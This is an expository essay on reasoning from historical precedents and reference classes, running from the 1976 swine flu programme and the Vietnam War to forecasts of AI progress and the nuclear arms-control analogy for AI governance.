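Sencer later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), written with Donald Millar, who had run it at the CDC. They write that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and compared the new virus with those of 1957 and 1968, until someone on Mathews's staff brought up 1918. This is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memorandum, which gave the 1918 death toll.

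The officials' argument about timing is better. In April 1918 there was an outbreak at an American army camp, but the disease did not spread widely until late summer. A quiet spring after Fort Dix therefore did not prove that the danger had passed, which was a good reason to keep watching and to make vaccine. The 1918 pattern also meant that nothing officials saw before the autumn could count against the comparison, because both more cases and no cases would have fit it.

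Sencer and Millar also argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was little to spend compared with the possible cost of a pandemic. However, they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on Fort Dix alone is open to serious debate. Neustadt and Fineberg do not object to making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the programme's reputation as a fiasco suggests, and concerns the injections, which officials could have made conditional on a second outbreak.

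### Neustadt and May's lists

Neustadt later taught a course on the uses of history with the historian Ernest May, and they set out their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed before discussing what to do. When someone offers a precedent, officials should list its likenesses to the present case and its differences from it. For the committee meeting of 10 March 1976, the lists might have read as follows.

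| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | The virus passed between people at Fort Dix; 13 fell ill and one died; nobody has found it elsewhere; most people under 50 lack antibodies |
| Unclear | Whether it will spread; how severe it will be; whether the vaccine has rare side effects; what dose children need |
| Presumed | A pandemic follows every antigenic shift; a second outbreak would leave too little time to vaccinate; manufacturers can get insurance |
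| Likenesses to 1918 | A related virus; an outbreak among soldiers; young adults without immunity |
| Differences from 1918 | Antibiotics can treat bacterial pneumonia; there is time to make a vaccine; related viruses were mild in the 1920s; the Victoria strain prevailed at Fort Dix |

The lists would have helped most with the presumptions. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist, had just written that pandemics came every 11 years, inferring this from three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. A history of influenza published in 1977 found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years. For each presumption, Neustadt and May recommend asking which new facts would change the official's mind. They call this "Alexander's question" after the man who asked it in 1976.

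The method is limited because people can list only the presumptions they notice. Insurance appears in the table because it later caused trouble, but Mathews might well have left it out, since he had received casual assurances that contracts would take care of liability. Neustadt and May also derived their advice from historical cases and classroom teaching, so it rests on their judgement of how those cases might have gone rather than on trials comparing officials who did and did not use the lists.

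### The Korean War and Vietnam

Officials may also choose a course first and look for a precedent afterwards. Yuen Foong Khong examined this possibility in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He used government records and interviews with former officials to trace which past events they had discussed, and found that the Korean War had the most influence.

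The Korean War seemed to show that the United States could save a country from a communist attack, but also that China might intervene, as it had in late 1950 when American troops approached its border. According to Khong, these lessons explain why President Lyndon Johnson intervened in Vietnam and chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over the heavier attacks that some commanders wanted. Officials who thought of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, drew the simpler lesson that they had to resist aggression early.

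George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued against comparing Vietnam with Korea. South Korea had a stable government and United Nations support, and its enemy had invaded openly across a border. Ball thought Vietnam in 1965 was more like Vietnam in 1954, when the French lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and, soon afterwards, the war. His colleagues replied that the Americans were not the French. Ball's argument amounted to a list of differences between Vietnam and Korea, but it did not change the decision.

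Sceptics object that leaders cite history mainly to sell policies they already favour. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private as in public, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since people also have to win over their colleagues in private. He argues more persuasively that a wish to justify intervention would account for any form of it, while the memory of Korea accounts for the particular form that Johnson chose. Even so, an official could have feared a war with China without thinking of the Korean War. The analogy fits the decision, but the records cannot establish what Johnson would have done without it.

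### Experiments on irrelevant cues

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can give some people a cue and withhold it from others. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich asked students of international conflict to read about an imaginary crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommend what the United States should do. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another version, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

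Students given reminders of the Second World War recommended stronger intervention than those given reminders of Vietnam, though neither set of reminders had any bearing on the right policy. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War, so they were probably unaware of the influence. This is the most direct evidence that a trivial resemblance can change a recommendation, but the students had little time and nothing at stake.

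The results of a related experiment are more disputed. *AI is Like…*, a review of the metaphors people use for AI, describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast recommended tougher policing more often, although a majority in both groups favoured it. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with some changes and found no effect of the metaphor. The original researchers then defended their result with new data. If a single word does influence policy preferences, the effect seems small and dependent on the circumstances.

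### Why people overlook useful precedents

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied the opposite failure, in which people know a useful precedent but do not think of it. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, they asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any beam strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten found this solution without help.

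Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups along many roads at once. About three-quarters of these students solved the medical problem when the researchers hinted that the story might help. Without the hint, only about three in ten did, even though they had read the story minutes earlier. This suggests that many students could use the analogy but didn't notice on their own that it was relevant.

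Dedre Gentner's distinction between surface and relational similarity helps to explain this. Two cases have *surface similarity* when they share visible features, such as people, objects or places. They have *relational similarity* when their parts affect one another in the same way. The fortress and the tumour share no visible features, but in both, a strong force does damage on the way to its target and several weak ones do not.

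In 1993 Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus had people read a set of stories and, about a week later, a second set that resembled the first in different ways. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and settings. But when the researchers asked which pairs supported sound conclusions, the same people preferred those with similar relations. People are better at judging a precedent than at finding one, so planners have reason to examine several candidates before settling on the first that comes to mind.

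The two kinds of similarity pointed to different templates for Covid-19. It resembled SARS on the surface, but its silent spread made it relationally similar to influenza. In 1976 most of the similarities between Fort Dix and 1918 were on the surface. The lack of immunity in young adults was a deeper one, because it affects how a virus spreads. Surface features such as a new virus's family are still useful, because related viruses often behave alike.

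Experts do better in some respects. When Michelene Chi and colleagues asked people to sort physics problems in 1981, beginners grouped them by objects, such as springs and ramps, while advanced students grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them. Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories during the 1990s and found that scientists constantly used analogies, nearly all of which were to other biological research. With Isabelle Blanchette, he also found that politicians and journalists debating Quebec's independence in 1995 drew most of their analogies from outside politics, including family life and sport. People outside the laboratory can evidently find distant analogies. But these speakers had time to prepare and wanted to persuade an audience, so their choices are weaker evidence of what occurs to an official in the first hours of an emergency.

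Practice in comparing cases also helps. Gick and Holyoak found that students who read two stories with the same solution were about twice as likely to apply it without a hint. In 2009 Gentner and colleagues reported that management consultants who had compared two negotiations were more likely to recall a case from their own experience that worked in the same way. These findings indirectly support the habit of comparison that Neustadt and May recommend, but not their particular lists.

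### What brings a precedent to mind

Officials do not always favour the most recent precedent. In 1976 they thought first of the 1918 pandemic, although the 1968 pandemic was only eight years old. In 1965 the Korean War influenced American officials more than Dien Bien Phu, which was more recent and had happened in Vietnam. British planners drew on the mild pandemic of 2009, and South Korea drew on MERS, but in both places the latest epidemic was also the one that officials had managed themselves, so these two cases cannot separate the effect of recency from that of personal experience.

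The evidence for vividness is stronger. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports three studies in which people asked to recall any instance of an event chose one as unusual as the instances chosen by people asked for an unusual one. Only the first group then made extreme forecasts, apparently because they did not realise how untypical their example was. They were forecasting their own feelings, not epidemics, but the same mistake is easy to recognise in 1976. The 1918 pandemic was by far the worst on record, and Krause (2006) writes in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that it has shaped research and public health for nearly a century.

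The physics experiment shows that professional training affects which features people notice, but it is less certain that training leads officials to the wrong precedent. In 1976, the doctors saw an opportunity for prevention, while the budget officials who read the same memorandum saw a CDC that wanted more money. Each group had been trained to look for such things but also had an interest in finding them, and the effects of training and interest cannot be separated in a case study.

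No experiment has isolated the effect of existing institutions on which precedent officials pick, so the only evidence comes from cases. The vaccine committee met every year to decide which influenza viruses to vaccinate against and whom to protect, so it treated the outbreak at Fort Dix as a question about vaccination. In January 2020 Britain's scientific advisers assigned the new coronavirus to the government's influenza modellers, who already had a model and a set of assumptions. Of the four effects, this one is the easiest to check before an emergency, because anyone can look up which committee will meet first and what it normally decides.

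## Which past cases forecast well, and which ones AI resembles

In 1976 American health officials reasoned mainly from a single pandemic. A planner can instead collect a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, and look at how those cases turned out. Psychologists call this taking the *outside view*, as opposed to forecasting from the details of the case at hand. It can work very well for routine tasks. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) describe Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but on average finished one day before it. The students also said they had usually finished earlier assignments one day before the deadline, so they could have forecast accurately by assuming this essay would go like the others.

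The obvious reference class for a student's next essay is the student's earlier ones. Forecasters have no such obvious choice for a new virus or for AI, so they can pick different classes and reach very different answers.

### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. An Englishman with tuberculosis then has a 90% chance of harm if he is classed by nationality and a 90% chance of benefit if he is classed by illness. He can't work out from these two figures whether to go. He would need data on how English people with tuberculosis have fared in Madeira.

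Every case has indefinitely many properties, and each property puts it in a different class. An outcome can have a different frequency in each class, and the frequencies alone do not show which is the probability for this case. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But a narrower class has fewer members, so its average is less reliable, and his rule sets no minimum size. It also does not determine which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other, as in Venn's example. The virus of 2019 raised the same difficulty, because it was a coronavirus that spread silently, and no well-measured epidemic had combined both traits.

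Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main definitions of probability, though some philosophers thought it only affected the definition of probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about the case to take into account. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of harm given that a traveller is English and the chance given that he has tuberculosis are both definite, and they do not contradict each other. That removes the logical puzzle, but the traveller must still decide which of the two should guide him.

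The problem is easier for people who make many forecasts. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce errors across many predictions, although they cannot settle any individual one. An insurer can check whether about 10% of the clients it gave a 10% risk of dying did die, and repeat the check for smokers, women and any other large group. A pandemic planner may make only one such forecast in a career, which is too few to check this way.

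### Expected deaths from the next outbreak

Suppose at the end of 2019 a planner wanted to know how many people worldwide would die in the next outbreak of a new respiratory disease other than influenza. The table lists three reference classes the planner could have defended, with figures based on common estimates of past deaths.

| Reference class | Deaths worldwide in each case | Average |
|---|---|---|
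| SARS | 774 | 774 |
| SARS and MERS | 774; 858 by late 2019 | 816 |
| Respiratory pandemics since 1889 | 1 million (1889); 50 million (1918); 1.1 million (1957); 1 million (1968); 0.28 million (2009) | 10.7 million |

The last average is about 13,000 times the second. British officials had based their scenario for other emerging diseases on the first row. Adding MERS would hardly have changed their figure, and the similarity between the two diseases' figures might have made them more confident in it.

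The average in the third row depends heavily on the 1918 pandemic, which accounts for 94% of the deaths. With the older estimate of 20 million deaths for that pandemic, the average falls from 10.7 million to 4.7 million, while the median stays at 1 million. At least four of the row's five pandemics were also influenza, though the question excluded influenza.

The more serious flaw is that this class contains only outbreaks that had already spread around the world. Forecasters can use it to estimate how many people would die if the next outbreak became a pandemic, but not how many deaths to expect when it might not. If one outbreak in ten became a pandemic, and the others killed about as many people as SARS, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.07 million. If one in a hundred did, it would be about 108,000. Nobody knows the true share, because many small outbreaks end before anyone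 records them.

WHO later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the widest class came closest. Wide classes aren't always better, since SARS would have looked like the right choice if the next virus had died out in a few weeks. An average of 1.07 million would also have been a poor basis for a plan, because nobody expected that outcome. The planner would have needed one plan for hundreds of deaths and another for millions, with some idea of how likely each was.

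### Forecasting with many finished cases

Researchers have tested several ways of using past cases more carefully, mostly in fields with long records. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, railways cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Flyvbjerg used such records in a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, lists their cost overruns, and raises the new estimate by a percentage that would have covered the overruns of an acceptable share of those projects.

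The guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004 drew on past railway projects, half of which had exceeded their estimates by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 57% to the estimate. Reviewers first applied this to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. The promoters had added £64 million for surprises, but adding 57% gave a budget of £400 million. The city eventually built a different, shorter route for £776 million, against a budget of £545 million, so the outcome doesn't directly test the original forecast.

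Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a method for forecasting the outcomes of political and commercial conflicts, which are closer to the problems emergency planners face. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over river water, and a list of possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose an outcome using their own judgement. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible outcomes it implied. The researchers used the outcome implied by the most similar case as the forecast, so the experts could not override it.

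Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, and those who used the structured method were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two past cases and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts were not randomly assigned to that group, so they may simply have known more, and eight conflicts are a small sample. Even so, this is the nearest thing to a trial of the lists that Neustadt and May recommend, and it suggests that writing down several precedents before forecasting is useful.

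*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests with business decisions. The first concerned private equity, in which investors buy companies and hope to sell them at a profit. Using a reference class of comparable deals produced better results than relying on a few deals that the investor knew well. The second test concerned forecasts of films' earnings. Similarity-based forecasting, which gives more weight to past films that resemble the new one, produced better forecasts than regression models. Those models estimate how much each feature of a film, such as its budget, usually adds to its earnings.

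### How similarity weighting works

The forecaster first collects past cases with known results. Then someone, ideally without knowing those results, rates how similar each case is to the new one from 0 to 1. The forecaster multiplies each result by its rating, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the ratings.

Suppose four past films earned $120 million, $80 million, $200 million and $20 million, and have similarity ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each film's earnings in millions by its rating gives 108, 48, 60 and 2, which add up to 218. The ratings add up to 1.9, so the forecast is 218 / 1.9, or about $115 million. An unweighted average would be $105 million.

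To test the ratings, the forecaster predicts each finished film's earnings from the other films and compares the prediction with the actual result. If the errors are large, the raters may be paying attention to features that do not affect earnings. This check needs dozens of cases, because with only a few the ratings can look good or bad by chance. Weighting also shrinks the effective sample. A standard formula for its size divides the square of the sum of the ratings by the sum of their squares. In this example it gives 3.61 / 1.27, so the four films provide about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones.

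The seven outbreaks in the earlier table are too few for this. If a planner rates SARS at 0.9, MERS at 0.8 and each of the five pandemics at 0.2, the forecast is about 4 million deaths. Lowering the pandemics' rating to 0.02 reduces the forecast to about 600,000. Both ratings are defensible, and no record of past forecasts could show which is better. The result would depend almost entirely on one person's opinion of how similar the diseases are, even though the calculation would look rigorous.

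### The dispute over the outside view

The same difficulty has divided people who try to forecast AI. The economist Robin Hanson argued that anyone predicting the distant future should look for a class of similar past changes, such as the arrival of farming and industry, instead of imagining the details. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied on the forum LessWrong that the evidence for this method doesn't support using it so broadly. That evidence comes from experiments, such as the one with the student essays, in which people predict a new case from others that are almost identical.

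In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented dialogue. Plato argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Both comparisons are plausible, and no statistics can decide between them. Yudkowsky therefore recommends studying how the new thing works, as engineers did when they designed a spacecraft for the first Moon landing. He admits this is difficult when nobody understands the parts well, but thinks that two people who disagree about a mechanism at least have something to test. He later proposed a rule of thumb that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases in the reference class more than they differ from one another.

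Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI scenario *AI 2027*, took the criticism further in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had noticed people using "outside view" to mean extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, trusting gut feelings and dismissing claims because they sounded strange. By his rough estimate, only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class at all. The experiments support forecasting from reference classes, but people were using the term to lend credibility to methods that nobody had tested in the same way. Kokotajlo objected only to the shared label, not to the methods themselves. Forecasters should name the method they are using, so that others can ask which class they chose and why.

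Several readers defended the term. Their best reply is that most people reason badly about causes in complicated matters, so even a loose reference class can improve on the detailed story they would otherwise believe. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, participants could also choose among many reference classes for every political question, and the good forecasters still did well.

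One critic gave an example of an AI forecast that people would have trusted less if they had looked at earlier claims. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the human brain, perhaps quite soon. But the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks had also seen insect-level intelligence in the much weaker machines of their own day, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated it to the 1970s.

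This example shows that a loose class can be useful as a warning, even when forecasters cannot get a number from it. The tournaments are weaker support, because their questions mostly had answers within a year or so, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Someone predicting the effects of advanced AI gets little such feedback. Kokotajlo's advice also takes very little effort to follow, since a planner only has to write "we are assuming that this disease resembles SARS" to make the assumption easier to question.

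### Electricity, or AI's own past

The most important disagreement of this kind is now about how fast AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. Electric power took about 40 years to make factories much more productive. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The first can be fast, but they expect the last to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think there are few mental tasks at which AI could far surpass trained people.

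Even among historical technologies, the choice of comparison matters. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons for its worst risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. It also lists seven great changes, from writing to the internet, and observes that societies eventually learned to govern the disruptive ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but seven such different events are a weak basis for predicting whether societies will learn to govern AI.

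Other forecasters treat earlier AI models as the reference class and extend their trend. The most popular measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

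Forecasts based on this trend have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which did not happen. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within two months a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.

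*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the tasks have changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

With that caution, a rough calculation shows how much a forecast depends on which part of AI's past it extends. Twenty months passed between the two METR reports. At one doubling every seven months, the 50-minute horizon would have grown to 50 × 2^(20/7) = 362 minutes, or about six hours. The models reached more than four times that. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have been about 39 hours, which is too high. Greenblatt gives doubling times of about 210 days for the whole period up to 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for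 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Forecasters face Reichenbach's choice between a wide class and a narrow one, because using all the data will give forecasts that are too slow if progress is speeding up, while using only the last year leaves few models to go on.

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model that led in January, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled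 people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It usually finishes much faster than that, so the horizon is not the length of time it works alone.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Electricity did little to help engineers improve electrical technology, but AI models already write much of the code at the companies that build them. If this makes the next models arrive sooner, and those models speed up the work again, AI progress could accelerate in a way that no earlier technology's progress did. The two leading sources of evidence on this point disagree.

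In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since Google released several models between them, but the report's finding is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave only a general impression.

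Outside researchers reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no obstacle to further acceleration. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. However, the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

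Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, or improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

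Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling progress requires researchers to accomplish four to nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner at this pace, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year.

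The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra had to assume how much labour matters relative to experiments, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but that experiment is a reason to measure the gain instead of asking people about it. The doubling is stronger evidence than the tenfold figure because it comes from the models' performance.

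### Solved theorems and unreleased software

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI surpassing experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in a wave of AI results between June and early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

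The work also covered many fields and took little computing. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results are complete solutions. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% are counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, so the models were not just searching for exceptions.

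These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can rarely go far beyond trained people in mental work. They are weaker evidence about adoption, because a proof is finished as soon as someone has checked it, while a hospital that buys an AI system has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Software lies between the two, because a program can be written quickly but is worth little until people use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but increased software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Testing, review and decisions about what to build may be limiting the gains. This resembles the factories that installed electric motors but kept their old floor plans.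 The delay need not last 40 years, though, because software companies can reorganise faster than factories, and AI may take over some of the testing and review.

Tasks without a clear right answer also lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to become clear. Kapoor was not surprised by the result. But Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

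### Observations that separate the two views

Some of this evidence fits both reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that time horizons double every few months, since they expect methods to advance faster than adoption. Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI still follows the historical pattern, and the first is whether simple models continue to predict its performance. This test cannot settle the dispute and is less informative than other observations, because those who extrapolate AI's progress also expect a smooth and rapid trend.

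| Observation | If AI follows electricity | If AI's own trend continues | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress inside AI companies | Steady, limited by experiments and investment | Rises as models do more of the research | About doubled at Anthropic; no significant acceleration at Google in October |
| Tasks that are hard to score | Far behind coding and mathematics for many years | Catch up after a short delay | Well behind, but improving |
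| Finished products and their use | Grow much more slowly than abilities | Soon grow at a similar rate | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% |

The first row matters most for predicting how fast future models will improve, and it needs better data. Evaluators could apply the same index to several companies and subtract the effect of extra computing power. If progress at Anthropic fell back to its earlier rate while its models kept improving, the case for compounding would be much weaker. If Google's index also began to rise twice as fast without a matching increase in computing power, electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI methods improve, though it could still be a good guide to how fast hospitals and factories adopt them.

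A planner can use different classes of past cases for different questions. Someone preparing for a dangerous model inside a company should use AI's own recent trend, because such a model can cause harm before any customer has adopted it. Someone estimating how many hospitals will depend on AI in five years has better reason to start from electricity and the internet, and should check that estimate against the number of AI systems hospitals actually use.

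## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

Forecasters compare AI with electricity to estimate how quickly it will spread. People who want governments to control AI are more likely to compare it with nuclear weapons. In *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and lists the issues each brings to policymakers' attention. Those who see AI as a product think of safety standards and purchasing rules. Those who call it a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding them, think of bias and of limits to what it can do. Those who compare it with nuclear weapons think of races between states and the global spread of dangerous technology.

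Several resemblances make the nuclear comparison attractive. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, and few other inventions offer a precedent for harm on a global scale. The rivalry between the United States and China also resembles the Cold War. Leaders of AI companies have encouraged the comparison by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a regulator on its scale, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has cited it as an example.

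### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies and policy papers, and kept those that examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and made recommendations about AI. The works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

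Hatz's main finding is that many works comparing AI with nuclear weapons use the comparison in ways that do not require close similarity, although critics usually object that the two are too different to compare. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals might behave. Others look for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage would probably fail for the same reason. Soviet spies also stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers cannot put off safety work and rely on secrecy to give them time for it later. Others cite the Baruch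 Plan to show that governments have seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, and argue that similar ideas for AI therefore deserve consideration.

This argument supports studying nuclear history more than it supports using it as a template. A planner who copies a nuclear inspection agency must assume that AI involves something inspectors can inspect. Hatz's selection of studies also favoured the analogy, since people who think it useless have little reason to study a nuclear case in detail. Hatz accepts that even a warning depends on some similarity. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is relevant only if today's rivals distrust each other's proposals in the same way.

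### An atomic energy agency for AI

The IAEA has promoted civilian nuclear power since 1957 and also checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Part of this work resembles an audit. A country declares how much plutonium and enriched uranium it holds. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a shortfall of that size is serious.

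Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want it to set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share AI's benefits. Many would audit advanced computer chips, which developers need in large numbers to train the most capable models.

Chips are in one way easier to audit than plutonium, because they can be counted individually. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error cannot account for 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than the checks that succeeded in nuclear arms control, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

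But hidden chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given AI ability, whereas physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it takes about 11,000, and after three about 3,700. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more sites.

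The largest difference is that a trained model can be stolen without anything going missing, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. A model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and these are a computer file. A thief can copy that file and leave the original and every chip in place, so inspectors who check only the chips would not detect the theft.

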